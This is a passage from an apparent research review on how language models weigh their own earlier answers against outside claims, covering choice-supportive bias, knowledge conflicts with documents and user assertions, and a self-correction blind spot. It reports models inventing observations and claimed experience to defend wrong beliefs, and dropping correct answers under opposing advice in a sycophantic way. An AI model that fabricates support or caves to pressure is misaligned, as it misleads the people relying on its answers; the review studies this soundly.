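Models often doubted their beliefs, but the doubt rarely led to a correction. In 36 of the 58 attempts that make up the 19.8%, the model went back to its original wrong belief. In one puzzle, Qwen3.8-Max had to find two objects in a room that faced the same way. It correctly picked a chair and a toy dog, then decided that the chair was turned because its backrest looked narrow, and chose a toy car instead of the dog. When models did correct a belief, it was almost always because the screen showed that they had already lost.

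The models also invented support for their beliefs. In 74% of the attempts, they reported seeing something that was not in the screenshot, and in 66%, they relied on supposed experience of similar puzzles. One puzzle asked for the three toys behind a red cylinder, which had a purple ball resting on top. Qwen3.8-Max counted four toys behind the cylinder. It noticed that the ball being on top would explain the extra toy, but dismissed the idea with "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen", and selected the ball.

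The sample contains only failed attempts, so it leaves out any in which a model formed a wrong belief, corrected it and solved the puzzle. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how often these models abandon wrong beliefs, and the true rate could be much higher. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions, produced the labels. One of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 92%.

The models also probably weren't always defending a belief. The most common kind of invented observation was a second look that repeated the original misreading. A model that mistakes a wall for a passage may simply make the same mistake again. But poor vision can't explain why models invented experience of other puzzles.

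Ding and colleagues found invented observations in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. They conclude that models use long reasoning to defend the wrong belief instead of checking it. But they counted any attempt with at least one invented observation, and a longer attempt has more chances to include one. Harder puzzles could also cause both longer reasoning and more invention. In a separate test, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 increased its success rate from 29.6% to 74.4%, so longer reasoning doesn't entrench errors in every model.

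A model's first idea also doesn't always decide its answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used puzzles with several correct solutions and found that models' commitment to one solution built up over much of the reasoning, with a jump when they first tried out an assignment. Those models had no error to correct, though, so they may have been less likely to stick with an early choice.

### What changes when a model sees its first answer

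The best-controlled evidence for this view comes from Kumaran and colleagues, whose question about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak appeared earlier. They varied three things in the prompt that gave the model an adviser's answer. The prompt either showed the model's own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The adviser agreed with that answer, disagreed with it, or gave neutral advice, with "xx" in place of an answer. The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Because the adviser was made up, the researchers could combine these conditions freely, and they tested each question in all 36 combinations.

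Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The model never changed a visible answer when the advice was neutral.

Psychologists call the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it choice-supportive bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had already reported signs of it in experiments on 19 models. The hidden-answer condition makes the new result easier to interpret than results from studies of people, because researchers can't make a person forget a choice and then ask again.

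The bias also affected confidence. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average when the advice was neutral and its answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high, even though seeing its own answer gave it no new information.

The second main finding seems to point the other way. When the adviser disagreed, the models lost much more confidence than Bayes' rule allows.

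| Model | Changed answer after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Same, first answer visible | Confidence change relative to Bayes' rule, opposing advice | Same, supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.4 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

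The last two columns show trials in which the first answer was hidden. OpenAI did not make o1-preview's probabilities available, so the researchers could measure only whether it changed its answer.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but it switched far too readily. With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy (no better than guessing), 0.92 for 60%, and 0.96 for 70%.

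Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for the choice-supportive bias. One was that the model copied the visible answer. They gave Gemma an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so its output still depended on the question. Another explanation was that text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. They invented cities and listed the latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before, even though all the necessary information was now in the context.

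The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. That seems plausible, but the new prompt also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a separate reason to discount the answer.

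The main questions tested recall, and the models answered with a single letter. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's behaviour on trivia questions also predicted its responses to multiple-choice maths problems fairly well. However, the researchers report the bias for only one reasoning model, o1-preview, which answered just 150 questions per condition. All of these models are now old. In the version of the paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues make the same two claims, that models favour their visible answers and overreact to contradiction.

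### How one model can be stubborn and easily shaken

The two biases can occur together. In the earlier example, an adviser with 70% accuracy should lower a model's confidence by 0.19, from 0.75 to 0.56, without changing its answer. Suppose the model is Gemma 3 12B.

If the first answer is hidden, the model's confidence drops 2.6 times as much as it should, to about 0.27, and it switches answers. If the answer is visible, seeing it adds about 0.21 to the model's confidence. The advice subtracts 0.38, which is still about 2.0 times as much as it should, so the model ends at about 0.58 and keeps its answer. These figures are rough because they apply averages to a single case, but they show how the same model can switch or keep its answer depending on whether that answer is in its context.

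The final confidence of 0.58 is very close to the correct 0.56 because the two errors nearly cancel. Gemma 3 27B is an even clearer example. When it could see its answer and received opposing advice, its average confidence was within 0.01 of the Bayesian value. But its confidence was 0.34 too low when the answer was hidden, and 0.14 too high when the answer was visible and the advice was neutral. Testing only the first condition would have made the model look almost perfectly calibrated.

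The balance differs between models. GPT-4o also gained confidence from seeing its first answer, but not enough to offset its reaction to disagreement, so it usually switched whether or not it could see that answer. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, but a model might become easier to sway if compaction removed its first answer from the context and kept a claim that contradicts it.

They suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too sensitive to opposition. In their account, ordinary sycophancy would also make a model give too much weight to advice that agrees with it, but they found very little of that.

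### Why errors persist

One explanation is that the model can't verify the solution it receives. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to follow a solution to an AIME problem, and would then have no good reason to prefer that solution to its own. This fits the case in which a model began to accept the solution after 17 thoughts, since it may have needed that much work to see that the solution was right.

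A model could repeat an error because the weakness that caused it is still present, even if the model gives no extra weight to its earlier answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and 62% of the time on MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in stories. The figures for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model were 32% and 59%.

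Shen and Yao also had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer, without telling it which was which. On MMLU-Pro, when only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 6.7% of the time. They interpret this as a preference for the results of longer reasoning. But a model that judged the two answers by solving the problem again would often repeat its mistake and choose the wrong answer.

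A second explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier text. The best evidence for this is the choice-supportive bias, because the question and the model's knowledge stay the same and only the visibility of its answer changes. An inability to verify can't explain that difference. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds some internal evidence from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model kept a wrong answer or adopted a right one, and fell when it abandoned a right one. The score followed the model's current answer rather than the truth. On new questions, the score's rise for kept errors held in that model and Llama-3-8B but not in three others.

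Consistency doesn't explain everything, though. If a model's own text made it resist the inserted AIME solutions, they should have become harder to accept as the chain grew longer, but in the case described they became easier to accept. Models can also recover from bad reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models sometimes gave the right final answer after a corrupted chain of thought, even when the researchers removed the question so that the model couldn't start again. Larger models recovered more often. A bad opening can still lower accuracy substantially, by nearly 20 points in one test covered later.

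A third possible explanation is that training rewards long searches. Reinforcement learning often rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues suggest that when a long, faulty chain happens to end correctly, the reward also teaches the model to favor long chains. The model might then keep searching even after it has found or received the right answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) provides some support. It cut chains of thought short and prompted for an answer, which made some wrong answers right, and earlier cuts corrected more answers. Further reasoning had apparently led the models astray in those cases. This shows that long searches can do harm, but not that rewarding length caused them. Reward for length also can't explain the choice-supportive bias in Gemma and GPT-4o, which answered without a long search.

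To separate these explanations, researchers could take questions that a model has answered wrongly and give it a solution clearly labelled as coming from outside, either a correct one or a similar one with a subtle flaw. The flawed solutions are needed because, as Garcia's experiment showed, some models will repeat whatever answer comes last. In some trials, the researchers would remove the model's earlier reasoning, and in others they would keep it but make the model answer soon after reading the solution.

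| Explanation | Earlier reasoning removed | Earlier reasoning kept, early answer required |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't verify the solution | It accepts correct and flawed solutions about equally often | It still can't tell them apart |
| The model stays consistent with its earlier text | It accepts many more correct solutions and still rejects flawed ones | It keeps its earlier answer |
| Training rewarded long searches | It keeps searching and may still drop a correct solution | It accepts more correct solutions than when it can continue |

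Removing the earlier reasoning is the more informative change, since it should help much only if the cause is consistency with earlier text. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues already have some of the necessary data, from the trials in which the solution came before any of the model's own reasoning. If the models rejected the solution as often in those trials as when it came later in the chain, consistency could not be the main cause. Related tests, covered later, examine models' "self-correction blind spot" and their ability to recover from bad reasoning or follow good reasoning from elsewhere.

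## The view that deference depends on the task and the evidence

Some researchers doubt that models have a general tendency to defer too easily or to cling to errors, because the experiments that show these behaviors usually give the models different things to read. The dog's hint was a bare suggestion in the prompt, while the AIME solutions looked like the model's own writing. These researchers think the response depends on how well the model knows the subject, what the outside claim looks like, and what the task requires.

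A model that follows well-supported documents and resists poor ones is weighing evidence. But a model's deference can also vary because its answers change with the phrasing of the question, which has nothing to do with evidence, so varying deference isn't always a good sign.

### Early studies of conflicting documents

This view grew out of research on knowledge conflicts. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. The models often gave the answer they had learned in training instead of the one in the passage. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) puts the rate at about 47% across seven models. But in 2023, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that contradicted what the models had learned, and by Jeripity Venkata's account the models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

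When the context also contained a passage that supported the remembered answer, models were less open to the contradicting passage and tended to side with their memory. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) calls this confirmation bias. The label may be too harsh, because by the Bayesian standard two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, and the model should keep the belief it had before reading them.

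*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Kortukov and colleagues found that models given real documents updated their answers more reliably than the synthetic tests had suggested. But a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing.

### A document alone, a stated answer, or an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies disagree because they put models in different situations, or "regimes". When a model reads one document and answers, the document's quality should determine whether the model follows it. When the model has already stated its own answer, whether it keeps that answer should depend on how well it knows the fact. When the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should override everything else.

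On this account, the models in the 2021 study seemed resistant to new information because the passages were incoherent. After a name swap, the other details in a passage still fit the original name. A fluent passage written for the new answer doesn't have this problem.

To test the predictions, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 simple factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each question came with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. In some runs, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In others, it answered first and then read the sentence after the words "New source disagrees". A smaller test used 100 of the questions and added an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. The obscure and well-known facts are the bottom and top thirds of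 the questions, ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well-known | Own answer first, obscure | Own answer first, well-known | Instruction to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
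| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Every model resisted the false sentence more after stating an answer first, though Gemini only slightly more. This fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models favour an answer they can see they gave. For GPT-5.5, at least, the answer had to appear as the model's own turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time in the conversation, but 98.2% of the time when a single prompt merely told it what it had said. Some of this difference could be due to wording, since only the conversation included "New source disagrees".

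The evidence that these situations work differently is weaker. Most models followed a lone sentence so often that their knowledge could hardly make a difference. Llama did not, and it followed the sentence much less often on well-known facts. Its gap between obscure and well-known facts was 1.9 in log-odds when it saw only the sentence and 1.6 when it had answered first. Familiarity therefore mattered about as much in both settings, although the theory predicts that it matters mainly after the model has stated an answer. In most of the cases where Llama resisted a lone sentence, it had known the right answer, though some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

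The push and margin that De Marez and colleagues describe could explain all of this more simply. A coherent passage pushes harder than one with a swapped name, a well-known fact has a larger margin, and a visible earlier answer may widen the margin further.

Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the experiment also didn't test whether the quality of the passages explains why the two early studies differ, because it used the same kind of bare sentence throughout. The early studies tested different generations of models, so passage quality may not be the whole explanation.

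The main limitation is that every sentence was false, so the results can't show whether the models tell good documents from bad ones. On their own, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many switches replaced one wrong answer with another, and none could produce a correct one. An instruction to ignore the document protected GPT-5.5 from false claims, but it would presumably have made the model reject true ones too. The paper's discussion also overstates GPT-5.5's weakness. It says the model follows the document on 94.6% of well-known facts even after stating its answer, but that is the rate for obscure facts, and the correct figure is 71.0%.

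### Tasks that need the document and tasks that need memory

Sun and colleagues examined the effect of the task more closely. They asked each model a question in several ways and kept the question only if the model answered consistently and rejected the alternatives. They then wrote or selected passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might answer that a boulder caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction could attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

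The simplest task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question, which required neither understanding nor memory. In other tasks, the model had to answer from the passage alone, from memory alone, or from both, reporting the disagreement between them.

Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered accuracy on the other tasks. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model of the six, had some of the largest drops. When it had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it had to answer from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with an agreeing passage. In both cases, it relied too much on the source it was not supposed to use.

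The questions came from datasets in which each question has two or more acceptable answers, and the plausible passages supported one of them. A model that changed its answer after reading such a passage may have updated sensibly, even though it broke the instruction, so the 33.7% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 accepted falsehoods two-thirds of the time. The type of passage may also explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than GPT-5.5 did under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test, since a bare false claim about a film director is probably easier to ignore than a realistic passage on a question with several defensible answers.

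Sun and colleagues also lengthened the plausible passages in two ways. Adding an explanation of why the passage was right made models rely on it more, which helped on tasks that required using the passage and hurt on tasks that required answering from memory. Repeating the passage to the same length worked about as well or better on the passage tasks and did less harm on the memory tasks, even though repetition, unlike an explanation, gives a reader no new evidence to assess.

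Models that grade other models' answers can also rely on their own knowledge when they should use the reference answer they are given. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether answers matched a reference answer, and on 50 examples it agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with one another. GPT-4o sometimes marked matching answers wrong because they contradicted its own knowledge.

### Wording that contains no evidence

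Repetition is one of many irrelevant features that can change a model's answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland.

Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered answer was clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in ordinary text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models may have learned even rare facts thoroughly, or that word frequency may be a poor guide to what was in their training data. A floor effect seems more likely, because with the standard question format the two models gave the remembered capital 0.0% and 2.1% of the time, which left almost no variation for frequency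 to explain.

Changing the prompt's format reversed the result. When the prompt contained the same false statement but ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", Qwen3-32B gave the remembered capital 95.2% of the time.

Unrelated text had large effects too. A paragraph of plant biology between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered the rate by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. Coherent passages that elaborated on the false statement raised the rate in all 31 models. This supports the idea that models respond to the quality of a document, but a similar amount of irrelevant prose sometimes raised the rate just as much.

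Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models give remembered answers 13 points less often on average, but made Ministral's Instruct models give them 21 points more often.

These prompts were raw text for the models to continue, without a chat format, chain of thought or any instruction to be truthful. "Of course" suggests that common knowledge will follow, so a model might only be predicting how such a text would continue. Some of the smaller models also had no memorized answer for the false statement to override. The GPT-2 models, for instance, couldn't name any of the book authors in the test even without a false statement. The results don't show how a current reasoning model would behave, but they are a good reason to distrust studies with only one question format, since such a study could conclude that Qwen3-32B always follows its context or that it almost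 never does.

### Claims from users and from documents

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and school maths. The prompts included a right or wrong answer, asserted as true by a user, in a document, or both.

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. Post-training strengthened this preference. In the Llama models, it lowered the ratio of user influence to document influence from 1.19 to 0.85. When the assertions used natural wording suited to the question instead of a fixed template, the preference nearly vanished and the models' own knowledge had less influence.

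Most models accepted correct claims far more reliably than they resisted wrong ones. When their own answer was wrong, they adopted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and source. When their own answer was correct, they kept it against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model selective if both rates are at least 50%, and impressionable if only the acceptance rate is. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the dataset and source.

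These labels don't reliably show how well a model tells right claims from wrong ones. A model that tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each claim would count as selective, although its d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, would be 0. A model that accepted 95% of right claims and kept 45% of its right answers would have a d′ of about 1.5 but count as impressionable.

Qwen3-8B with chain of thought fell just short of being selective because it kept 45% of its right answers. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, it kept 57% and still accepted right claims about as readily as before. This is unexpected, since ignoring outside claims would mean accepting fewer right ones too. Perhaps the instruction made the model check claims more carefully.

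Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models without chain of thought. Standard training used questions without claims, and mixed training added right, wrong and conflicting claims from users and documents. The d′ values in the table are approximate because they count every lost right answer as an accepted wrong claim.

| Model and training | Right claims adopted | Right answers kept | Approximate d′ |
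|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 92% | 18% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 88% | 31% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 65% | 67% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 86% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 79% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed | 65% | 59% | 0.6 |

Mixed training made both models selective, largely by making them more reluctant to accept claims. They became only modestly better at telling right claims from wrong ones. Standard training alone produced about half of that improvement, probably because the models got better at answering the questions. Mixed training still raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54% to 71%, averaged over prompts with right claims and prompts with wrong ones.

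### Valid and invalid critiques

The critique experiments by jbarnes850 suggest that models judge critiques better when they know the subject. Qwen3.5 9B had a d′ of 2.29 on science questions and 1.35 on common-sense questions. These results are tentative because they come from one researcher's own post about small open models.

The larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when they were confident in it. Invalid critiques changed 22% of Qwen3.5 9B's more confident correct answers and 51% of its less confident ones. For the 0.8B version, the figures were 81% and 83%, so confidence made almost no difference. But discrimination didn't improve steadily with size. The 2B version had a d′ of 1.06, lower than the 0.8B version's 1.55. An earlier run with 150 questions had shown a smooth improvement, which disappeared when jbarnes850 tested 969.

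In a follow-up, the prompt also reported that a panel of reviewers had voted on whether the model should change its answer. The critiques stayed the same, but the panel recommended the opposite of what each critique warranted. A 5–2 vote lowered Qwen3.5 9B's d′ from 1.53 to −0.10, so the model no longer distinguished valid critiques from invalid ones. Gemma 4 26B-A4B's d′ fell less, from 1.48 to 0.60. When the vote was 4–3, Qwen's d′ was 0.63.

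jbarnes850 calls this "source confusion", in which a model mistakes social authority for evidence. But the opinion of seven reviewers can be evidence. If each reviewer were right 70% of the time and they judged independently, a 5–2 vote should multiply the odds of the panel's recommendation by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13. A 4–3 vote should multiply them by only 2.3. The models were therefore right to respond less to the closer vote. It's hard to say whether they responded too much overall, because the experiment didn't specify how reliable the reviewers were.

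### Comparing confidence in memory and in the document

If confidence helps a model judge outside claims, developers could have it compare its confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the source. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to do this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. They used six sets of factual questions and gave the models a correct document with each question in one run and an incorrect one in another.

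In rule-based confidence reasoning, the model gives one answer from memory and one from the document, and a fixed rule chooses between them. The rule that worked best overall kept the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it exceeded a threshold. Another rule, from the 2024 benchmark ClashEval, chooses the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Rules based on confidence in memory worked better than the equivalent rules based on confidence in the document.

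In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model chooses between its own answer and the document's. The prompt includes a warning that the document may be wrong. In the explicit version, the model writes out its confidence in its own answer and checks the document against its factual knowledge before choosing. The accuracies below are averages over the six datasets.

| Model and method | Correct document | Incorrect document | Average |
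|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, reads the document directly | 93.3% | 10.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, threshold rule | 81.4% | 52.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, explicit self-guided | 87.1% | 51.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, reads the document directly | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, threshold rule | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, explicit self-guided | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-guided after preference training | 82.5% | 42.3% | 62.4% |

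Self-guided reasoning worked best for the GPT-4o models, raising GPT-4o's average by 24.2 points from 53.9%. The gains look large partly because half of the documents were wrong. GPT-4o mini scored 59.0% without any document, which was better than when it read documents in the usual way. All the methods in the table also lowered accuracy somewhat when the document was correct. These averages imply that explicit self-guided reasoning would help GPT-4o mini only if more than about 13% of its documents were wrong. A developer with a more reliable search system would probably do better without it.

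Llama-3-8B did worse when it relied on its own reasoning than when a rule determined the choice. Asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, it correctly recalled that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It failed to recognize that this answered the question, and accepted a document that said Philadelphia because the document was detailed and the model had no information about Daley's time in other cities.

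Huang and colleagues addressed this with preference training on the model's own arguments. When the model's answer was wrong, they showed it a correct document and asked it to explain why the document was right. They then told it, falsely, that the document was wrong and asked it to defend its own answer. They trained the model to prefer the first argument. When the model's answer was right and the document was wrong, they did the reverse, training it to prefer the argument for its own answer.

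Preference training raised Llama's average by 8.9 points over untrained self-guided reasoning. Accuracy improved when the documents were incorrect and improved slightly when they were correct, so the training did not simply make the model rely less on every document.

The method helps little when the model doesn't know the subject. Llama answered only 19.3% of the ClashEval questions correctly without a document, and preference training raised its average on them from 49.4%, when it read documents directly, to 49.8%. Confidence can also be misplaced. FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time, and on these Llama's accuracy with correct documents fell from 91.3% when it read them directly to 70.0% after preference training. The model had probably become more willing to trust outdated memories.

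## Whether models treat their own text differently from others' text

A model might judge a passage by its content alone, or also by who appears to have written it. If apparent authorship matters, the model could correct a wrong answer in a user's message but miss the same wrong answer in its own output.

Earlier results seem to conflict on whether models trust their own text more. Choice-supportive bias suggests that models trust their own visible answers too much. But the reasoning models given correct competition solutions often doubted them, even though the solutions looked like the models' own thoughts. Both results could hold if models are more willing to question a passage in their chain of thought than a finished answer.

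### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models the same wrong answers in two positions. None of the models used a long chain of thought. In the external condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, and the model replied. In the internal condition, the wrong answer came at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In one example, the wrong answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model corrected the error at some length when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

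The "blind spot" compares the two correction rates:

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's own output) / (correction rate in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own output has a blind spot of 75%. A value of 0 means the model corrects errors equally often in both places, and a negative value means it corrects its own apparent errors more often. The formula divides by the correction rate for users' messages, so a model doesn't get a large blind spot merely because it lacks the knowledge to correct the errors.

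The average blind spot was 64.5%. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output, the blind spot fell by 89.3%. The table shows average correction rates across the 14 models.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's output | Same, followed by "Wait" | Blind spot | Blind spot with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 45% | −5% |
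| School maths with an added error (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 79% | 10% |
| Harder maths with errors that models really made (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 68% | 19% |

The last two columns use the average rates in the table, so they differ slightly from an average of each model's own blind spot.

Models varied widely in how often they corrected errors in their own output. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of them, while Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off corrected 0.4%. Two older proprietary models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in users' messages but only 42.7% of those in its own output.

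These results show that position matters, but they don't show that models trust text because it is theirs. Another possible explanation is that a user's message calls for a new reply, which gives the model another chance to answer the question, while a reply that already contains an answer can end there. The success of "Wait" fits this explanation, because a model can't naturally end its reply on that word. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to "conversational role".

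"Wait" also suggests that there is an error, and in this benchmark there always is one. A model that retracted every answer after "Wait" and tried again would therefore do well. The results show that "Wait" makes models more likely to revise, but not that it makes them better at telling when they should, because the same word might also make them abandon correct answers.

### Learning to correct mistakes

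Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and in some cases a negative one. The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison because the same weights can be run with thinking on or off. Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 11.7% of the errors in its own output with thinking off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised the rate to 86.8%, so the model was able to correct most of these errors even with thinking off.

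Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning data consists mostly of polished answers, so it contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. In five such datasets, the median example contained no correction markers, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hold on". In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of this gap arises because reasoning traces are much longer.

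To test the idea, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces with corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On school maths, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own output, up from 1.9%. Over 98% of the traces weren't about maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking. Its correction rate for users' errors dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%, which made the blind spot look a little smaller.

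Tsui also changed the model's internal activations without changing the text, using the average difference between the two conditions in activations at the end of the error. Shifting the activations by this difference, towards the state that a user's error produces, raised Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. This is better evidence that role matters than the correction rates alone, because the shift left the model able to end its reply. But it closed less than half of the gap between the two conditions. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

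Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state. At each step of writing, a matrix describes how the disturbance passes to the next step, and multiplying these matrices gives its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a marker such as "Wait" restores correction when its relative effect on the internal state is greater than

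(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This threshold is no use for a model with a blind spot, because when ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative and any marker with an effect would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu call it "vacuous" in this range. They illustrate the success of "Wait" with a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot to fix. In their proof, they also derive that the marker's effect must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it. They treat a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as an internal disturbance, although both are inserted text in Tsui's benchmark.

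Petrova and Vejsiu's experiments add little support for their explanation. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models without any intervention, but the four rates they list (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. The 64.5% is the same as Tsui's average for 14 models. Their figure of 6.9% after "Wait" is exactly what an 89.3% reduction from 64.5% would give, so they may have calculated it from the earlier results instead of measuring it. The training-data explanation has much better support.

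### Distractions in the chain of thought

If models had learned a general ability to drop bad reasoning, they should also recover when someone else's text interrupts their chain of thought. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this on 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their recoverability test used questions that a model had already solved. They cut the model's chain of thought at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through. They then added "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question, and let the model continue.

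On 200 maths questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered and gave the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. In coding, the average was 59.1%. Skill at solving problems did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average score on the maths benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

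The training-data explanation can't fully account for this. AM-Thinking-32B, a reasoning model trained on 2.84 million examples before reinforcement learning, still usually failed to leave the distraction. Reasoning models may be bad at noticing that they are working on the wrong problem, even if they are good at noticing arithmetic slips.

Some models seem to have lost track of the question when the distraction came at the very start. The average recovery rate was 55.9% in that position, compared with 76.7% when the distraction came a fifth of the way through. Models usually begin by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal put the distraction after the first paragraph of the original reasoning, the average rose to 84.5%. The restatement added no information, since the full question was in the prompt in every case.

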